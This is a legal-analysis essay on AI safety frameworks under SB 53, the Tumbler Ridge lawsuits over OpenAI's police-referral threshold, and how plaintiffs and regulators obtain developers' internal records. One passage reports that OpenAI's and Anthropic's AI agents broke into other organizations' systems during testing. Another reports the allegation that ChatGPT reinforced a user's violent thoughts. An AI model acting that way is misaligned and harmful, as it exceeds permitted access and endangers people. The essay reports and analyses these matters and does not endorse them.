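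OpenAI's best answer is that it had a reason to write two documents. It described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and SB 53 doesn't require a company to turn every voluntary precaution into a legal duty. If a court treated every voluntary precaution as a duty, developers might cut their voluntary policies down to the legal minimum. The compliance framework also covers much smaller disasters, so a SAG finding that a model is unlikely to kill thousands of people doesn't show that its risk is acceptable under both documents.

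A court should probably use the more detailed policy to interpret words in the less detailed one, but not to add promises to it. If OpenAI uses the same cybersecurity tier in both documents, its past decisions about that tier are good evidence of what the words mean. But if Anthropic left a safeguard out of its compliance framework, adding it from the Responsible Scaling Policy would create a new obligation. If Gallagher's description is right, Anthropic's compliance framework contains fewer promises to interpret, so this argument is less useful against Anthropic.

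The attorney general could also argue that the fuller policy is itself legally binding. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. But the law refers to "a" framework that the developer writes and publishes, which suggests that the company can choose which document the state can enforce. OpenAI's reading is more natural, though the definition gives the state a serious argument.

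OpenAI's choice of the newer document in May 2026 shouldn't affect earlier launches. In February 2026, OpenAI answered the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex in a statement Nolan published, and it did not argue there that a different document was binding.

The ban on misleading statements gives the state another way to use the voluntary policies, because it covers what a developer tells the public about its management of catastrophic risk, not only what it says about its official framework. Suppose Anthropic announced that it had completed every test required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, but its records showed that it had skipped two. Even if the policy isn't binding under SB 53, the announcement could violate the law unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

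An investigator should also find out whether staff assessed each model under the compliance framework separately from the voluntary commitments. If they used one assessment for both, the company would struggle to argue that the two have different standards. Separate assessments, with different tests and reasons, would support the company's claim that it keeps its legal duties apart from its voluntary ones.

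## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and the meaning of "imminent and credible risk"

OpenAI reports ChatGPT users to the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk that they will harm someone. In June 2025, it reviewed an account whose owner had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. It banned the account but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself.

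Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government are now suing OpenAI. The "imminent and credible risk" threshold comes from OpenAI's internal protocol for police referrals, not from its Preparedness Framework. The main claim is negligence, and in a negligence case a company's policy is only evidence of reasonable care. But OpenAI says it did not alert police because the account did not meet the threshold, so a jury may have to decide what the threshold meant in June 2025.

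### Confirmed, reported and alleged facts

OpenAI has confirmed the basic events. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered she had opened a second account. In April, Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police to the first account.

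Evidence of an internal disagreement comes from anonymous sources. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts indicated possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. In her letter, O'Leary later confirmed the ban and the decision not to refer the account, but she didn't mention any disagreement. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) could give the impression that OpenAI confirmed the disagreement too.

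In a British Columbia Supreme Court claim that Fortune (2026) reported in March, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event. In April, families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco. In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The families also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them.

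People who were at the school filed another 30 complaints in September, which The New York Times (2026) described as a significant expansion of the case. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs' main new allegation is that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them.

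One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiff alleges this "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it firsthand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said that he oversees both the investigators and the legal department, and that political and public relations factors played no part in the decision. In the remarks Bond reported, Kwon did not say who made the decision. Emails and meeting invitations from June 2025 should show who took part, including anyone else from Lehane's team.

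### Different wordings of the threshold

OpenAI has described its threshold in several ways. According to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, the company announced in August 2025 that a small team reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others. Its fuller descriptions came after the shooting, including one in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which it published the day before the families sued in April.

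| Date and source | Wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, a spokeswoman's account in The Wall Street Journal | "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | Covers only serious physical harm |
| February 26, 2026, O'Leary on the June 2025 decision | "credible and imminent planning" | Refers to planning, not risk |
| February 26, 2026, O'Leary on the revised criteria | "potential risk of imminent violence" | Can apply even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing |
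| April 28, 2026, OpenAI | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Omits "serious physical" |

The difference between "risk" and "planning" probably matters most. Someone who owns a gun and writes every night about hating their classmates may be dangerous without planning anything in the chat. Reviewers could reasonably decide not to report that person if they were looking for a plan, but would find the decision harder if they were looking for risk.

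OpenAI has also been inconsistent about whether a referral is automatic. It told The Wall Street Journal that human reviewers "are able to refer" dangerous cases, which leaves them a choice. In April, it wrote that in such cases "we notify law enforcement", which sounds like a fixed practice. The April wording is weak evidence of what reviewers had to do ten months earlier.

Some of these differences may be accidental. The Journal paraphrased the spokeswoman, but The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* put the same words in quotation marks. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson PC, quotes a version with "imminent" before "credible" and attributes it to the company's internal policy. A court would need the protocol as it stood in June 2025 and any training notes that explained it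 to reviewers.

"Imminent" is vague because it doesn't specify a number of days. It is also ambiguous, because an "imminent risk" could mean that violence is about to happen, or that the person is already dangerous even if nobody knows when they might act. The eight months between the ban and the attack don't show that the reviewers' decision was reasonable when they made it, because they couldn't have known about that delay, even though it seems to help OpenAI on the first reading.

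The plaintiffs say the investigators found the threat "credible", but OpenAI's threshold required the risk to be both imminent and credible. The Journal's sources described an indication of "potential" violence, which is weaker still. To show that OpenAI ignored its own threshold, the plaintiffs need evidence that someone also thought the violence was imminent, or that the staff didn't treat imminence as a separate requirement.

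If the "planning" flag was a category in an automated system, it shows why the conversation went to a human reviewer but not what the reviewer concluded.

### What earlier cases could show

The most useful records may concern other users. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarized another Wall Street Journal report, about a meeting on referrals to the authorities. Some employees wanted OpenAI to make more than its usual 15 to 30 a year, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

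Suppose staff at a meeting like this reviewed ten earlier cases to decide on referral criteria. OpenAI had reported four of the users, who had all named a target and a date. It had not reported the other six, three of whom had named a school and owned a gun but hadn't mentioned a date. Notes from the meeting would suggest that OpenAI didn't consider violence imminent without some sign of when it would happen. But if one of the four reported users had given no date more specific than "before the end of the school year", the company would have trouble arguing that "imminent" meant within days.

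A lawyer could then look for the cases most like Van Rootselaar's. If OpenAI had reported a user who described similar scenarios and gave no more detail about timing, it would need to explain why it treated Van Rootselaar differently. If it had declined to report several such users, the June decision would look consistent with its past practice, though it could still have been careless.

Ten cases would not set a precise limit, because staff might have chosen them for being difficult or memorable, and any two could differ in several ways at once. OpenAI might have reported one user because of the date and another because of a previous arrest. The reasons in the notes would therefore matter more than the number of referrals. Because OpenAI made these decisions in private, they would not be a course of performance.

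The purpose of the meeting also matters. If an employee argued "we should start reporting people like this," that would help OpenAI, because the employee was proposing a new rule and implying that the old one didn't require a report. "These people meet our criteria and we aren't reporting them" would help the plaintiffs, because it is a claim about the existing rule. The date matters too, because criteria that staff agreed on in May 2025 should have guided the June decision, but criteria from September could not have.

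The figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year is, by itself, weak evidence of how strict OpenAI's threshold was. If reviewers sent 40 serious cases to senior staff and OpenAI reported 30, the threshold was fairly easy to meet. If they sent 4,000, it was very strict. A lawyer should ask for the number of cases at each stage of review and the reasons OpenAI gave when it rejected a recommendation to call the police.

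Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and could be a useful witness about how the team handled earlier cases, but may not know what happened in June 2025. OpenAI would question Marple's objectivity because Marple has publicly criticized the company and supports mandatory reporting laws.

### Whose reading was the company's

If the plaintiffs are right that the investigators recommended a referral, the court will have two conflicting judgments from inside OpenAI. Which one represents the company's reading depends on who had the authority to apply the threshold.

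In August 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as "authorized to take action". If that authority included police referrals in June, a reviewer's finding that the case met the threshold would be strong evidence of how the company interpreted that threshold, and the leaders who stopped the referral would have to explain why. If reviewers could only make recommendations, their finding was an expert opinion that the decision-makers could reject, but it would still be good evidence of the danger OpenAI knew about.

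The final decision may not be an interpretation of the threshold either. If an executive wrote, "No target, no date, so this isn't imminent. Don't refer," the executive would be applying the threshold and helping to define "imminent." If the executive wrote, "I agree this is imminent, but we can't be seen calling the police on our users," the executive would be accepting the investigators' reading and overriding the policy for another reason. "Don't refer" without an explanation could mean either.

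This is why the dispute over Lehane matters. Either a public relations executive or an investigator could apply the threshold correctly or incorrectly. But if the plaintiffs prove that someone without training in threat assessment rejected the investigators' finding, a jury may doubt that the decision was about imminence at all. If Kwon is right that the investigators and lawyers handled the case without political pressure, the decision is better evidence of what OpenAI thought its threshold required.

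The staff might also have worried about setting a precedent. Suppose someone in the June debate wrote, "If we report this one, we'll have to report hundreds like it." The writer might have believed that OpenAI had seen many similar cases and had not treated them as imminent, and the files on those cases would show whether that was true. Or the writer might have accepted that this case met the threshold but not wanted the work or the publicity. The comment would then be evidence of a motive for not reporting, but not of what "imminent" means.

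"We'll have to report hundreds" might still hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because it suggests the company knew it had many worrying users and no good way to handle them.

### The looser criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible" because a dangerous user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

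The loosened criteria mostly help OpenAI as evidence of what the old rule meant. A company doesn't need to loosen criteria that already cover a case, so the change suggests that reviewers in June 2025 had expected users to reveal more about their plans. It also fits O'Leary's description of the old test as a search for "planning". But she wrote the letter 16 days after the shooting, when OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe the June decision as correct under a rule it had since improved. Reviewers' instructions from before the shooting would be much better evidence that the old rule was strict.

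The plaintiffs could argue that the threshold hardly changed. OpenAI still calls it "imminent and credible risk", and the new criteria may only correct a mistake in how reviewers applied those words. On that view, the account had met the threshold all along. The letter alone can't settle this, because O'Leary didn't quote the old criteria or explain which of the new ones the account would meet.

The change is more useful to the plaintiffs as evidence that a better procedure was possible. Rule 407 limits their use of improvements made after the shooting, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes may predate the shooting.

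If OpenAI had adopted the flexible criteria earlier, for example in November, it could have used them to review the accounts it had already banned for violence. Reviewing old cases takes time, but OpenAI could have limited the review to accounts that staff had debated reporting, and there were presumably few of those. The protocol's change logs should show when each part took effect and whether anyone suggested such a review.

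Altman apologized, but he did not say that the account had met the threshold. A person can regret the result of a decision without believing that it broke the rules, so the apology does not prove that this one did.

### Privacy, over-reporting and hindsight

OpenAI defends a strict threshold by arguing that most people who write about violence never commit any. They may be writing fiction, asking about the news or describing their fears. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. According to Edelson PC, it also told the Globe and Mail that officers arriving unannounced might distress a young person.

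The numbers can support this argument. Suppose OpenAI finds 5,000 users a year who write about gun violence in a worrying way, and five of them will attack someone. If it reports them all, the police will investigate 4,995 people who were never going to hurt anybody. Some of those visits could go badly, and users who need help might stop confiding in the chatbot. Many people were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report conversations to the police.

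But OpenAI could report more people without reporting everyone. If trained reviewers could narrow the 5,000 to 100 people and still include four of the five attackers, OpenAI would have to explain why a chance to prevent four attacks didn't justify 96 unnecessary reports. According to the Journal's sources, about a dozen employees debated Van Rootselaar's account, which suggests it had already stood out from most of the others.

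Hindsight is a problem for the plaintiffs because jurors will know what happened in February 2026 when they read messages from June 2025, and ambiguous sentences will look like obvious warnings. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear, and he saw the lawsuits as a questionable way to regulate speech. The files on similar users who never hurt anyone would help correct for hindsight by showing how unusual the account looked at the time.

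OpenAI can also argue that a report to police might not have prevented the attack. The Journal reported that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Police knew things about her that OpenAI may not have, and the attack still happened. The plaintiffs can answer that officers who already knew about the guns would have taken a warning from OpenAI more seriously. A court would need the police records to judge either argument.

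The second account creates another risk of judging the reviewers in hindsight. Its messages could show how ChatGPT responded to the shooter, which matters to the claim that the product was defective, but not what reviewers knew when they banned the first account.

### The order to release the chat logs

On December 3, 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley denied OpenAI and Altman's request to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's general right of access to court records. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed many of the conversations.

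OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley held that the company had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI also pointed to British Columbia's privacy law and the ongoing police investigation, but the police had not asked her to seal the logs, and the province opposed sealing them.

Corley allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons and explosives. She rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She set December 8 as the release date for the rest of the logs. According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), the plaintiffs are due that day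 to file amended complaints that quote the logs extensively.

The logs from before the ban could greatly clarify the threshold, because they contain the facts that OpenAI decided did not meet it. If the shooter had written only violent stories, the decision would be consistent with a fairly ordinary meaning of "credible". If she had named her school and described a gun she owned, OpenAI would have to defend the decision mainly by pointing out that she hadn't given a date.

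The dates of the exchanges will therefore matter. The Canadian Press described a Mother Jones report that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute". If this happened before the ban and reviewers saw it, they had evidence that she was making weapon parts. If it happened on the second account, it has no bearing on the June decision.

Corley has not decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the shooting. Her order covers the shooter's conversations with the chatbot, so the plaintiffs still need OpenAI's internal messages to find out why the company decided not to call the police.

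## Obtaining the records through discovery and government demands

A private plaintiff usually gets internal messages like those in the Tumbler Ridge case through discovery, and only after convincing a judge that the lawsuit should go ahead. Governments can often demand them without suing.

### From the complaint to the documents

A company's first response to a lawsuit is often a motion to dismiss, which argues that the case should fail even if every fact in the complaint is true. The judge decides whether those facts plausibly support a legal claim. At this stage the plaintiff has only public material, such as the framework, system cards and press reports of leaks. Federal judges often pause discovery until they decide the motion. In a contract case, a judge who thinks the promise plainly means what the company says it means can end the lawsuit before the plaintiff obtains any internal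 records.

If the case survives, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1) lets each side obtain through discovery any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. The court judges proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor usually helps someone suing an AI developer, because the developer holds nearly all the records. A document can be discoverable even if it proves nothing by itself or would be inadmissible at trial.

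X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone, and asked for OpenAI's source code to help show that Apple could have included xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied the request on grounds of relevance and proportionality in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026). He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and wrote that even if it had been relevant, the plaintiffs would first have had to look for the information in less sensitive places. OpenAI had already provided technical descriptions of the software interfaces and offered to agree that neither side would rely on the code.

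Someone suing over a safety framework should ask for the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for accepting a filter before asking for the filter's code.

The plaintiff requests documents in writing under Rule 34. The two sides then negotiate search terms and a list of custodians, the people whose files the company will search. If the company refuses or gives an evasive answer, the plaintiff can ask the judge to order a proper one under Rule 37(a). In the xAI case, the lawyers settled nearly all of these details themselves but disagreed about whether the custodians should include Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI. Ray asked OpenAI for a written argument before deciding.

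The choice of custodians, the people whose records are searched, can determine which documents turn up. In the earlier example, an engineer wrote to a colleague that a filter's 94% success rate wasn't sufficient. If neither of them is a custodian, a search of the SAG chair's mailbox will miss the email unless someone forwarded it there. Discovery can also reach records from the top of the company. In Elon Musk's lawsuit, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the board's brief removal of Sam Altman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*.

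Documents often leave out what everyone in the room already knew, but Rule 30(b)(6) lets a plaintiff question the company itself under oath. The plaintiff lists the topics with reasonable particularity, and the company must choose one or more people to speak for it and prepare them with the information reasonably available to it. A witness for OpenAI couldn't avoid a question about the March meeting of the SAG just by saying they had missed it. The procedure suits questions such as "Who could reject a safeguard that missed its target?" If the plaintiff asks what "sufficiently minimize" means, the company will object that this is a question for the court, and the witness will probably give a rehearsed answer.

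A company worried about who will see its documents can ask for a protective order. Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause can limit access to trade secrets and other confidential material, sometimes to only the other side's lawyers and experts. A Safeguards Report that explains how testers got past a filter would probably qualify. Such an order mostly governs what the parties exchange in private. Keeping a document secret after someone files it in court is harder, as OpenAI found when it tried to seal the Tumbler Ridge chat logs.

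Discovery and government demands can't produce records that no longer exist. Once a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant material, even if no statute requires it to keep that material. Rule 37(e) applies when a party fails to take those steps and, as a result, loses electronic records that it should have preserved and can't restore or replace. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavorable or deciding the case against the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

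If OpenAI's chat system had automatically deleted messages after six months, the June 2025 debate about the shooter's account would have been gone by the end of December, several weeks before the attack. The plaintiffs would have no remedy under Rule 37(e) unless OpenAI should have expected a lawsuit by then, for example because someone in the debate had warned of one. If the system had still been deleting messages in March 2026, after the shooting and the first lawsuit, OpenAI would risk serious sanctions.

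MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* reported that a judge ordered Ilya Sutskever to hand over a "self-deleting" memo in Musk's case over OpenAI. Even after a message disappears for one person, someone else may still have a copy.

### Whether other models and other users are relevant

The hardest argument in discovery will probably be over records of other decisions. A plaintiff suing over one launch will want to see how OpenAI judged the safeguards on its other models, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will want to know which other users it reported to the police. OpenAI can object that the lawsuit is about one model or one account.

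Insurers and their customers have argued over the discovery of internal records for decades because an insurer, like an AI developer, writes one text and applies it to thousands of people. Their disputes usually concern claims manuals (the insurer's internal instructions for handling claims), other policyholders' files, and the drafting history of a clause.

Requests for claims manuals are the easiest of these to justify. In *Glenfed Development v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court ordered an insurer to produce its manual in a coverage dispute. Courts had admitted such manuals as evidence in similar disputes, so it was reasonable to think this one might lead to useful evidence. The closest equivalent at OpenAI would be the instructions it gave reviewers on when to refer a user to the police. Those instructions apply to every case, so the company can't object that they concern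 other users.

Courts are more divided over other customers' files. In *Colonial Life v. Superior Court* (1982), the California Supreme Court let a policyholder's lawyers contact other people whose claims the same adjuster had handled and obtain the files of those who consented. The policyholder had accused the insurer of unfair practices, and a pattern of similar treatment could help prove it.

The Texas Supreme Court, by contrast, rejected this kind of discovery in *In re National Lloyds* (2014). A homeowner thought her insurer had paid too little for storm damage, and a trial judge ordered the insurer to produce files on other claims from the same city. The order covered only certain storms and adjusters, but the Supreme Court still found it too broad. Houses differ in their condition and in the damage they suffer, so an insurer's payment to one owner reveals little about whether it underpaid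 another.

The Texas decision would help OpenAI, because models and users differ at least as much as roofs do. But the homeowner disputed the size of a payment, not the meaning of a word. If OpenAI told one team that "imminent" meant within a week and another that it meant within a year, the difference would matter even if the two teams' users had little in common.

The California decisions have limits too. The court in *Colonial Life* allowed the search because a pattern of conduct was part of the claim, which makes it closer to a deception case than a contract case. Both decisions applied California's discovery rules, which are broader than Federal Rule 26(b)(1).

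Courts have disagreed about how much a clause's drafting history matters in pollution insurance cases. For years, a standard clause excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental", and policyholders wanted to use the clause's history to show that their policies covered gradual leaks. In *ACL Technologies v. Northbrook* (1993), a California appeals court held that this history could not change the result, because "sudden" could not reasonably mean "gradual". The same year, in *Morton International v. General Accident*, New Jersey's highest court declined to enforce the clause as written, because insurers had told state regulators that it merely clarified existing coverage when it cut coverage sharply.

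Both courts were deciding the meaning and effect of the clause, not a discovery request. But their reasoning also applies to discovery, because a document that can't affect the meaning of a clause isn't relevant to it. A judge who finds the text plain may therefore refuse discovery about its history or its use in other cases. In New York, a plaintiff who needs the records to show that a phrase is unclear could be required to show that before getting them. A California judge has to consider evidence provisionally before deciding what the words could mean, so refusing to let the plaintiff look for any is harder to justify.

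A plaintiff can sometimes get the records by adding another claim. Minutes from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group showing that the company knew a filter was weak are relevant to negligence even if the judge thinks "sufficiently minimize" is clear. But the added claim has to survive a motion to dismiss, and a judge may notice if the plaintiff added it only to get the records.

On the whole, plaintiffs have a better argument for seeing a developer's decisions about other models than policyholders have for seeing other people's claims. When a company applies the same phrase to several models, those decisions may be the only evidence of where it sets the threshold. Producing them should also take less work, because a developer makes only a handful of major threshold determinations a year and has promised to document them, while an insurer might have to search thousands of files.

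Records about other users are harder to obtain. OpenAI could quickly produce the files on its reported 15 to 30 police referrals a year, but there may be far more cases that reviewers considered serious and didn't refer. The files also contain private conversations of people who never hurt anyone. A judge could order OpenAI to produce reviewers' notes with the names removed, or a sample of cases from the months before June 2025, and exclude the full conversations.

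### A set of requests about "sufficiently minimize"

Suppose OpenAI had promised a bank that it would follow its Preparedness Framework. In March, it launches the model whose cyberattack filter caught 94% of dangerous requests, though staff had wanted 98%. In June, criminals use the model to attack the bank, and the bank sues. The bank's lawyers want to know what "sufficiently minimize" in the framework required, and the first draft of their document request would probably ask for too much.

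| What the bank asks for | What a judge might order |
|---|---|
| All documents explaining "sufficiently minimize" | Guidance, training notes and SAG papers on cybersecurity safeguards, from April 15, 2025, when OpenAI published version 2, until the June attack |
| Every Safeguards Report and SAG decision on any model | Those for models OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity before the March launch, including any safeguards the SAG rejected or sent back |
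| All messages about whether any safeguard was good enough | Messages about this filter from January to June, in the files of the SAG's chair, the Safeguards Report's author, the engineer who tested the filter and the executive who approved the launch |
| Every efficacy threshold OpenAI has ever set | Documents sufficient to show the target and result for each cyberattack filter, and the reason for accepting any that missed |

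The bank should fight hardest for the words about rejected safeguards, since the approved ones can't show what OpenAI thought was too weak.

OpenAI would want biology left out and would probably succeed, as Google did with its Incognito documents. The exception would be a SAG paper on biology that explained how to apply "sufficiently minimize" in every area.

The date range is also open to argument. The bank might want drafts from before April 2025. OpenAI would object that private intentions don't count. That objection would be weaker if OpenAI defended itself by describing what it had "intended", as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could hardly rely on its private intentions in court and refuse to let the bank check them.

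The phrase "documents sufficient to show" in the last row is a common compromise. OpenAI could produce one reliable table of targets and results for each model, plus the papers that gave the reasons, instead of finding every email that mentions a target. The bank could then ask for more about any result that looked odd.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had brought trade secrets to OpenAI's hardware business. Apple asked for expedited discovery, which would give it some material earlier than the normal schedule allows. On October 13, US District Judge Edward Davila granted part of the request. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes what he allowed and what he refused.

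Davila ordered OpenAI to produce the guides, scripts and checklists it used to interview Apple employees for its consumer hardware group. He also ordered the defendants to produce conversations between two named people on a single messaging app since January 1, 2026. These requests identified a kind of document, a group of people or a period. He allowed Apple to question three individuals, but not a fourth for now. Apple could also question OpenAI's corporate representatives on topics that included the jobs and responsibilities of the people involved.

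He refused to expedite a request for "all documents" on OpenAI's research into metal finishes, power management and batteries because he thought the request belonged in ordinary discovery. He also put off every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined". He gave Apple five days to discuss the definition with the defendants and propose a narrower one.

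A request for all of OpenAI's "safety concerns" would invite the same reaction. A request for "SAG decisions that applied the phrase 'sufficiently minimize' to cybersecurity safeguards" is much harder to call amorphous. Davila thought OpenAI's complaint that Apple was rummaging through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous", but he pointed out Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of the secrets at issue. A plaintiff who identifies the exact sentence in dispute similarly tells the defendant what is at issue.

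Narrowing the definition soon gave Apple access to more evidence. Davila expanded the order on October 27 after the two sides agreed on new wording, according to InternetUA's *Apple отримала доступ до нових доказів у справі проти OpenAI* (2026). Apple could now get testimony from OpenAI about its work on batteries, power management and metal finishes where that work related to Apple's technology. Two weeks earlier, Apple had failed to get all the documents on those subjects. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had to disclose more about its recruitment.

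The case is only a rough guide to a dispute over a safety framework. Apple needed a special reason to get documents early, and Davila accepted its argument that logs and other digital traces might disappear. A plaintiff on the normal schedule wouldn't need such a reason, and might get some of the documents Davila refused to expedite. But Davila called even the narrowed requests "quite broad", and most safety plaintiffs won't have Apple's budget for arguing about them.

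### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can seek a company's records without filing a lawsuit by sending a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or testimony. The company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, but courts generally do so if the information is reasonably relevant to a lawful investigation and the demand isn't too vague or burdensome.

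On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

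Requesting both marketing and safeguard records makes sense in a deception investigation, because the FTC can compare what a company told the public with what its staff told each other. The agency doesn't need to show first that a safety framework is a contract, or that "sufficiently minimize" is ambiguous. It also has more latitude to seek records about other models, since it is investigating a company's practices rather than one customer's injury.

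Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Testimony could be especially useful where the documents contain little detail. For example, an executive who approved a launch with a one-line email can be asked under oath what the email meant.

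### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's AI Office could deal with developers only informally until August 2, 2026. After that date it could compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Its powers over general-purpose models start with requests for information and escalate from there.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires it to prepare, and for anything else needed to assess whether the developer is complying. The Commission has to explain the purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the developer's lawyers wrote them.

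SAG minutes could fall within such a request. The Commission would be enforcing the AI Act, not OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it could use the minutes to check how the company had justified a model's remaining risk. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to make sure the minutes and the justification agree.

If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal testing and safeguards. Ray refused xAI similar access in Texas, but xAI was a competitor, while the AI Office is a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

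The first requests followed the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

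As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The companies may have a serious defense, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies, they can also argue that the Commission doesn't need their testing records to assess compliance. The Commission could reply that it can't tell whether the exemption applies without seeing some of those records.

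### Whether private plaintiffs can get the same material

A plaintiff probably can't get a company's files by asking the FTC for them. Federal law restricts what the agency can disclose from an investigation, and material it obtained through civil investigative demands is exempt from public records requests. The FTC can share the material with state attorneys general who promise to keep it confidential. If the FTC sues, some of the evidence may become public in court.

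The records aren't much easier to get through the European route. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information it receives, including source code. Anyone in the EU can request documents from the Commission under its general transparency rules, but it can withhold them to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests.

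Plaintiffs usually do better to request records from the company itself. An email that OpenAI gives the FTC is still in OpenAI's files, and a plaintiff can request it under Rule 34 like any other email. Asking for "everything you gave the FTC" works less often, because judges tend to be wary that a government investigation may cover subjects unrelated to the plaintiff's case. Answers that a company wrote specifically for the European Commission are harder to get, since respect for a foreign regulator has sometimes led US judges to refuse to order their release.

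Litigants can also obtain testimony given in another private case, even one about a different subject. In May 2026, a court ordered OpenAI to give authors and news organizations in a copyright case the testimony that three executives had given in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit origins, according to Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*.

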